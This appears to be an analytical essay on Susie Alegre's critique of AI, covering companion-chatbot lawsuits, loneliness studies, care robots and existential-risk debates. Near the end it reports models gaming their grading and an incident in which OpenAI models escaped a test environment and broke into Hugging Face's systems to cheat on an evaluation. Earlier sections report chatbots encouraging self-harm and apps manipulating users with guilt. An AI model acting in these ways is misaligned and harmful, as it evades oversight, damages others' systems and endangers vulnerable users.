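On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway accepted that the app could count as a product under product liability law, and she said she was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She did not rule on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, because at that point in an American lawsuit the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

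In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this case and several others, so a jury may never decide the question. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. The latest entry in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, dated 24 February 2026, describes the settlement as pending and reports that an Orlando law firm is demanding a share of the fees.

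The Texas suit that prompted Alegre's article, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), concerns two children, J.F., aged 17, and B.R., aged 11. It alleges that chatbots encouraged J.F. to harm himself, turned him against his parents and presented killing them as a reasonable response to limits on his time online. It also alleges that the product exposed both children to sexual content. On 6 January 2026 the parties told the court they had settled and asked it to pause the case, as Mealey's reported in *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

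The Texas case also illustrates Alegre's point about access to justice. An arbitration clause, a contract term that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, had put one child's claims on hold. Once the arbitrator had decided that the clause did not cover those claims, a magistrate judge lifted the hold in October 2025, ten months after the families sued. Two specialist organisations represented the families, which is help most people would not have.

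Public authorities, which do not depend on that kind of help, have started to sue. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a case against Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January, the day after news of the settlements. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Alegre told Nevala on Pondering AI that individual lawsuits would never be the whole answer but would alert legislators, and she has been roughly right so far.

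The suits are less helpful to her argument against guardrails. The Texas families' lawyers claim that it was "manifestly feasible" to build a much safer product at little or no extra cost, a common argument in design-defect cases. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline, but only until the company had fixed the defects. Alegre thinks no such fix is realistic. If the lawyers are right, the deaths and injuries are evidence for better safeguards, and she needs other evidence that a well-made companion would still do harm.

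### From a few cases to a general ban

A few terrible cases can show that a product is capable of contributing to a death, but not how often it does or how the harm compares with any good it does. Baggot puts the combined users of companion apps in the hundreds of millions, and some people in any group that large will be suicidal or psychotic for other reasons. Reporters are also much more likely to hear about the worst outcomes than about uneventful ones. On the other hand, some cases may go uncounted because families never see the conversations.

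Similar evidence suggests that companion chatbots help some users. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The result is weak because the students were volunteers describing their own experience and there was no comparison group. It is roughly as strong as a widow's belief that her husband would have lived without the chatbot, so anyone who relies on one should take the other seriously.

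Subliminal advertising is also an imperfect precedent, because nobody wanted it and the public lost nothing when it was banned. Millions of people choose companion apps, and some say they value them. Alegre responded on Policy Prompt by asking whether anyone needs an AI friend. Most people don't, but the law does not usually require adults to prove they need something before they buy it.

Her wording would also miss several of her own examples. Microsoft did not sell its Bing chatbot as a companion, yet the chatbot declared its love to the journalist Kevin Roose and insisted that he did not love his wife. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that the Belgian man's chatbot was probably not sold as a relationship either. Adam Raine, an American teenager who died after confiding his suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, had started using it for homework. Even Character.AI might fall outside the ban, since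 the company marketed its chatbots as "interactive entertainment", according to Kentucky's complaint. If a ban depends on what a product is for, companies can try to avoid it by describing the product as something else. Alegre partly recognises this, as she wants penalties for advertising that tries to get round the law, but people can become attached to a chatbot however it is advertised.

### What studies of loneliness have found

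Researchers have begun to test Alegre's central factual claim, that companions deepen loneliness, and have found some benefit over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder) and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, people who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

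Alegre worries that people will gradually give up on each other, and a week is too short to test that. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage faded with heavy use. People who used the chatbot most each day, whatever the version, were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less.

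This is the best support for Alegre in the research so far, but it is limited. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the results don't show how they would have fared without one. The chatbot was also ChatGPT, not a romantic companion app.

Her claim about manipulation has better evidence than her claim about loneliness. Baggot describes a second Harvard study from 2025, which examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to say goodbye. Many popular apps sent messages that played on guilt or the fear of missing something, and many users said they had stayed longer than they wanted out of guilt, curiosity or anger. This design serves the company, and it is objectionable even if the user isn't vulnerable and the outcome isn't tragic. Legislators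 could ban it without banning companion chatbots.

Baggot's article reaches several of Alegre's conclusions, including that constant affirmation leaves people worse at dealing with friends who have needs of their own. It does not cite her, and her article doesn't seem to have had much influence on academic writing about companion chatbots. Baggot, a Catholic ethicist, disagrees with her about the remedy. He thinks companions can help autistic people and trauma victims practise social skills. He would forbid chatbots to claim a life story or feelings for a child, but would not ban them.

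### What legislators and companies have done since

In February 2023, before Alegre wrote, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's owner to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for data protection failings, including inadequate age checks, so a company that corrected those failings could go on selling artificial partners to adults.

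In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill close to Alegre's narrower ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, AB 1064, would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors, when adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely. He instead signed SB 243, a milder law that relies on the kind of guardrails Alegre dismisses. According to TechInformed, it requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention self-harm and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to software. It also lets people sue if they can show that a breach injured them.

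Character.AI then went further than the state had, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It did so late the next month. By then the company had spent a year in court with Garcia. This gives some support to Alegre's view that liability concentrates minds, even when it is only civil.

State laws on children's use of chatbots have since moved towards her position. In September 2026 Newsom signed legislation that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a stricter law on 28 October. With users under 18, chatbots may not pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be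 human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that they may not pretend to be a friend either. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for violations, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) adds that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot.

New York has therefore accepted the main point of Alegre's article, that a relationship with a chatbot can itself be harmful even if every message is polite. The law also avoids the weakness in her wording, because it lists what a chatbot may not do rather than relying only on the company's stated purpose for the product. Regulators will still have to decide when a friendly homework helper has begun to make users dependent on it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is still untested.

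Protecting only children requires companies to check every user's age, including that of adults who want to confide in a chatbot. A total ban would avoid this. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer several ways to check age, at least one of which does not need government identification, and must delete the data afterwards.

None of these American laws stops adults from buying an artificial partner, and one that did would probably face a constitutional challenge. According to MTSU's First Amendment site, Conway held in the Garcia case that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive what the chatbots produce. European governments have more room to restrict companions because private life and free expression are qualified rights there, but they would need good evidence that a complete ban was necessary when narrower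 rules were available. In her article, Alegre invokes the user's right to life and right to think freely, but she does not discuss the rights of an adult who understands what a companion is and wants one anyway.

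## AI in use: creative work, care, women and warnings about future AI

Alegre's criticism of companion chatbots is part of a wider complaint about products already on the market. She thinks companies tend to automate the part of an activity that people value and leave them the chores. Her favourite example, which she recounted to The Evolving Leader, is a conversation with a developer who described a device that would respond to the moods of elderly people who struggle to communicate. She said it sounded like a dog. The developer objected that dogs poop, and she asked why nobody was designing a machine to pick up the poop.

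### Creative work and cultural heritage

For Alegre, "the work is the point". She has written stories and poems since childhood, whether or not anyone would publish them. She told Nevala on Pondering AI that writing is how she thinks, and that her book's chapter on creativity began with the Hollywood strikes of 2023 and ended, to her surprise, with the International Criminal Court. Someone who asks a chatbot for a finished chapter misses discoveries like this. The argument is about what making things does for the maker, so it holds however good the chatbot's chapter is.

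She has some evidence for it. In Humanism Now's *Susie Alegre on the Algorithmic Assault on Human Rights*, she cites research in which students did much better with generative AI, then fell below their original level once they lost it. This sounds like *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in a Turkish high school, although that experiment compared students with their classmates, not with their own earlier marks. Students who had practised maths with a plain version of GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in an unaided exam than those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss, which fits poorly with Alegre's dismissal of guardrails on companion chatbots.

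On Pondering AI, Alegre also said that relying on generative AI in place of artists is "the end of the evolution of human creativity", because the technology only recycles what people have already made. She connects this with intangible cultural heritage, such as languages, folktales and customs, whose destruction she describes as an international crime and a possible warning sign of genocide. The legal comparison is a stretch, because the International Criminal Court's founding treaty mainly covers deliberate wartime attacks on buildings such as temples and museums, and flooding the market with dull novels is not an attack of that kind. But she is right that international law treats culture as worth protecting.

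Results from 2026 contradict the recycling claim as a general statement about AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude can't have copied the proof, because nobody had written one. It may have recombined known methods, but mathematicians do that too. Sometimes AI has gone further. OpenAI's AI generated a proof of another famous problem, the Unique Games Conjecture. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

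Fiction may differ from mathematics because a computer can check every line of a proof, which lets an AI system keep trying until something works, and no comparable test exists for a novel. Models that learn to produce plausible prose could still make books more alike. The proofs also do not weaken Alegre's argument about the maker, since Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not mean that a mathematician who dreamed of proving it has done so.

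Wheeler quotes her calling the training of AI on copyright work without consent or payment "intellectual asset-stripping". This complaint about money doesn't depend on originality either. Most writers can't afford to sue over it, but the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 won restrictions on AI without having to take a technology company to court.

### Care robots in Japan

Japan has spent heavily on robots for elderly care, and Alegre says in several interviews that many of them ended up in cupboards. She says the staff became carers for the robots, which made the job more of a grind and took away the human contact that made it rewarding. She credits researchers without naming them, but the details match the work of the anthropologist James Wright, author of *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023).

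In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes spending three months with engineers who ran a national care-robot project, then seven months at a care home. Staff there tried three machines: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a humanoid. In the Tech Won't Save Us episode *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, Wright said that, as far as he knew, the engineers visited a care home only once in those three months. They thought of care as a series of separate tasks, such as moving a body or feeding it. At the home, which had about 60 residents and 25 staff, carers talked to people constantly while lifting them or brushing their teeth.

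The robots gave staff extra tasks. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's list, which says staff had to move, clean and start up the robots, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them in use and put them away afterwards. This closely supports Alegre's account, though the evidence comes from one home.

Wright's findings about Hug, the lifting robot, support Alegre less well. She says machines should take over the back-breaking lifting and leave the conversation to people. More than 80 per cent of the home's carers reported back pain, yet they rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other robots. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Alegre prefers an exoskeleton that the carer wears, which might avoid this objection because the carer still holds the resident. The home eventually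 adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which do a job the carers didn't want.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a study of many homes, the economists Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that homes with more robots kept more of their staff and that carers' effort shifted towards "human touch" tasks, the opposite of what Alegre describes. Their summary for the Cato Institute, based on surveys in 2020 and 2022, also reports fewer bed sores and less use of restraints, but more falls in homes that used robots to help residents move. Well-run homes may buy more robots, so these figures can't show that the robots caused the improvements.

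The same economists, with Ellie Xi, address that problem more directly in a study published in August 2026. It uses 2017 data from about 860 homes and differences in how early and how generously Japanese prefectures subsidised robots. According to Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, homes that adopted robots had fewer problems keeping staff and employed about 26 per cent more people. The extra staff were all on flexible, often part-time contracts, so these jobs are not quite the properly paid care work that Alegre wants.

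The two kinds of research conflict less than they seem to. In the surveys from 2020 and 2022, the link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which give carers information about residents and don't need anyone to introduce them or clean their fur. Alegre is probably right about humanoid and companion robots, but wrong if she means Japan's care robots in general. Giulia De Togni, a researcher at Edinburgh University who has watched engineers test care robots in Tokyo, takes a similar view in Asia Times (2026). She found a big gap between crowded care homes and staged demonstrations, some of which engineers partly controlled remotely. She expects aids for lifting, mobility and routine monitoring to be the most widely accepted.

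Alegre told The Evolving Leader that depriving people of human touch might amount to inhuman or degrading treatment, which the law forbids absolutely. A judge would probably agree only in an extreme case. After Alegre's interview on Policy Prompt had ended, Paul Samson observed that ageing countries may have nobody available to do care work, and wondered whether families should refuse help because it comes from a robot. Wright argues that the shortage of carers is partly a political choice, because Japan pays them close to the minimum wage and has been reluctant to admit migrant workers.

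### Sophia and other invented women

In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, when Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel. Wheeler recounts that Sophia has also been on the cover of *Elle* in Brazil and an "Innovation Champion" for the United Nations Development Programme. On Pondering AI, Alegre called the robot "a simulacrum of a woman" and compared it with the obedient robot wives of *The Stepford Wives*. She makes the same criticism of companies that have announced female AI chief executives, since a board can then claim to have a woman in charge without appointing one. Her third example is DevTernity, a software conference whose website advertised women speakers who did not exist. The organisers cancelled the conference after a newsletter writer noticed.

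Alegre borrows an explanation from researchers in the Netherlands who look at technology through a "Pygmalion lens", named after the mythical sculptor who disliked real women and fell in love with his statue of a woman. On Policy Prompt, she adds a simpler explanation, that too few women work in technology to point out when an idea is terrible.

These examples are memorable but don't show much about what AI does to women's careers. Sophia and the robot executives were mostly publicity. Hanson Robotics made both Sophia and one of the executives, the rum company Dictador's Mika. DevTernity's organiser could have invented a speaker just as dishonestly with a stock photograph.

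Alegre told Humanism Now a story that illustrates her point about who takes part in discussions about technology. A group of professional European men assured her that digital identity systems were safe because nobody could see a person's data without consent. She asked what consent would mean to a 13-year-old girl in a refugee camp whose dinner depended on saying yes.

Alegre got another example from ChatGPT in early 2023. It described Susie Alegre as nobody in particular, and when she asked who had written *Freedom to Think*, it listed more than 20 names, only one of them a woman's. The book came out in April 2022, after that version's training data ended, so the model had no information about who wrote it. The guesses are better evidence of bias than the failure to identify her, because they show what sort of person the model tended to name as the author of a book about thought.

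The most serious harm to women that Alegre discusses is sexual imagery made with AI without the subject's consent. She told Nevala that dealing with it required a specific criminal offence, not a grand theory of AI. The UK Parliament passed a law creating such an offence in 2025.

### Hype, robot rights and distant risk

Alegre thinks much of the public argument about AI goes wrong by treating AI as a single thing. On Policy Prompt, she called it a "massive bucket of different things" and compared being for or against AI to having one opinion about the whole periodic table, including gold and radioactive substances. She says talking about AI this way also makes it seem inevitable, which discourages people from refusing any particular product.

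Alegre discussed warnings of AI catastrophe in CIGI's *Can We Have Our AI Cake and Eat It Too?*, an article with contributions from four of the think tank's experts. She wrote that perhaps the most dangerous thing about AI was the hype, which distracts people from thinking rationally. She argued that while technology leaders call for regulation, or even a pause, their companies gain time to make everyone dependent on their products. She advised governments to consult experts on safety and human rights rather than "AI salesmen". Her book describes some of the harms she thinks deserve more attention, including the badly paid work done in Kenya, Uganda and India by people who sift descriptions of murder and child abuse so that chatbots can learn to recognise them.

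Another contributor to the CIGI article, Duncan Cass-Beggs, argued nearly the opposite. He agreed that many kinds of AI need little or no regulation, but wanted to stop anyone from developing systems capable of global catastrophe until they are demonstrably safe. He therefore shares Alegre's view that AI is many things, and considers one of them extremely dangerous.

The warnings have become harder to dismiss as sales talk. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, where Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said that superintelligence is closer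 than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about such risks. Governments need a plan even if both men are wrong about the timing, and Alegre's commentary doesn't offer one for this kind of danger.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, not how ministers spend their time, so Alegre could still be right about legislators.

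Her position still has defenders. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that the latest warnings from AI companies crowd out the question of what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They object to treating risk as a property of the model, because that puts its developers in charge of the solution. Their main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Journalists wrote about a rogue agent, whereas Domino and Weedon stress the human decisions behind the test and that an OpenAI team had spotted an agent from the experiment on the internet in May.

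They are right about the human decisions, but the incident also makes present harm harder to separate from distant risk, because the models did something OpenAI had not intended that harmed another company.

Alegre argues that people who want rights for robots often overlook how far humans still are from having their own rights respected. She also argues that treating a machine as an independent being allows its maker to disown what it does. If her dog injured someone in the park, she would have to answer for it in court, even though the dog is sentient, and by the same reasoning OpenAI is responsible for what its models do.

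The analogy with dogs works for liability but does not settle whether a machine could deserve any protection. The law holds owners responsible for their dogs and also forbids cruelty to dogs, and the two rules do not conflict. Alegre should instead fear the kind of legal personality that companies have, which can shield the people behind them. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots, making them "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Owner liability also applies only after harm is done. It gives a dog owner a reason to buy a lead, but it would be little use against a disaster of the size that Christiano and Hinton describe.

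### A treaty, existing law and autonomous weapons

Alegre dismisses proposals for a global AI body or treaty partly because, as she told Nevala, they imply there is no law at present. They also let governments say "we can't do anything until we've done everything". Wheeler quotes her dismissal of "grandiose new global regulators" and lists the existing laws she would enforce instead, on privacy, discrimination, labour, the environment, intellectual property and crime. When Humanism Now asked her for a practical recommendation, Alegre suggested giving Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission the money and powers to take on AI cases. This proposal is cheap and specific, and it is probably better than starting a new agency staffed by AI enthusiasts.

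The UN Human Rights Council has since endorsed her main legal point. On 6 October 2026 it adopted without a vote Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights. The law professor Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* that the resolution reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI. It also asks states to take account of human rights when they write their own rules. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Like other Council resolutions, it does not bind governments, but it shows that an international body can restate existing duties without telling anyone to wait for new ones.

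Existing law is weakest where the danger crosses borders. Alegre said on Policy Prompt that a country should protect the people within its borders whatever other countries do. That is sound advice for chatbots or recruitment software, but it won't help much if a system built abroad gets out of control.

In *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*, Alegre proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The laws of war forbid attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage expected. Alegre told The Evolving Leader that this depends on what a reasonable human commander would decide, and she doesn't see how anyone could be sure of a proportionate result without a human in the loop. It would also be unclear who was responsible if a software fault led to a massacre.

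Human commanders misjudge proportionality too, and one who launched a weapon without knowing what it would do might be liable under existing law. Enforcement is the harder problem. When Samson asked why there was so little urgency, Alegre admitted that it is hard to press for an agreement if key powers won't join. A ban of this kind still needs a treaty, so her objection must be to treaties about AI in general. An agreement limited to systems capable of catastrophe, along the lines Cass-Beggs suggests, would be about as specific as one on weapons.

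### "I'm not selling AI"

Reviewers of *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* have mostly liked it. House of Ethics calls it richly researched and far from a dry legal manifesto, and Wheeler praises Alegre's insistence that people remain accountable when machines fail. One of Wheeler's examples is the Post Office scandal, in which British managers trusted the Horizon accounting software over hundreds of sub-postmasters whom courts then wrongly convicted. Horizon was ordinary software, so the example lends some support to Alegre's view that even a simple machine can do harm if an institution trusts its output. Sabrina Ramet also reviewed the book in the academic journal *Human Rights Review*. Most of the published response seems to have come from reviewers and podcast hosts, with less from scholars who build on the book or test its claims.

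The Freethinker's review was the least positive. Its reviewer found the book "incredibly biased against technological development" and sometimes hyperbolic, for instance in suggesting that AI art might make people lose their humanity entirely. The reviewer points out that artists can use AI to try out ideas, but acknowledges that Alegre credits AI with revealing hidden words in a burnt Roman scroll and helping to restore a Rembrandt.

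When people complain that she overlooks AI's benefits, Alegre usually replies that she isn't selling AI, so it isn't her job to explain why anyone should buy it. Plenty of other people do that, she says, and nobody expects someone who warns about climate change to list its advantages. She adds that the benefits of one kind of AI don't justify another, so the value of software that spots early cancer doesn't make a chatbot doctor a good idea.

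That is a good answer from someone reporting harm, but it is not enough from someone who wants a ban. A ban takes away a product's benefits along with its harms, and a judge deciding whether it was proportionate would weigh both. Alegre therefore has to consider what companion chatbots do for the people who like them, though not the benefits of other uses of AI, such as protein folding.

Legal advice shows how this can go wrong, although she has not proposed banning AI from it. When Scott Allender, co-host of The Evolving Leader, suggested that AI might help people who can't afford a lawyer, Alegre doubted that it was better than nothing. She told Humanism Now that even AI trained specifically on American federal cases got the law wrong 60 to 80 per cent of the time. She seems to have combined two studies from 2024. *Large Legal Fictions*, by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, found that general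 chatbots gave false answers to between 58 and 88 per cent of its questions about federal cases. *Hallucination-Free?*, by several of the same researchers, found that specialist legal tools did so 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Even that rate is alarming in a courtroom, although the systems tested are now two years old. But error rates alone don't show whether a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer is better off using such a tool than getting no advice.

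The Freethinker also objects that Alegre has a "very diminished notion of human agency", in which courts and regulators protect helpless people from machines. This is a little unfair, since she regularly tells audiences that they needn't buy AI products and should ask what they are for. But the example of the screenwriters in her own book supports the objection, because they won their protection by organising and going on strike.
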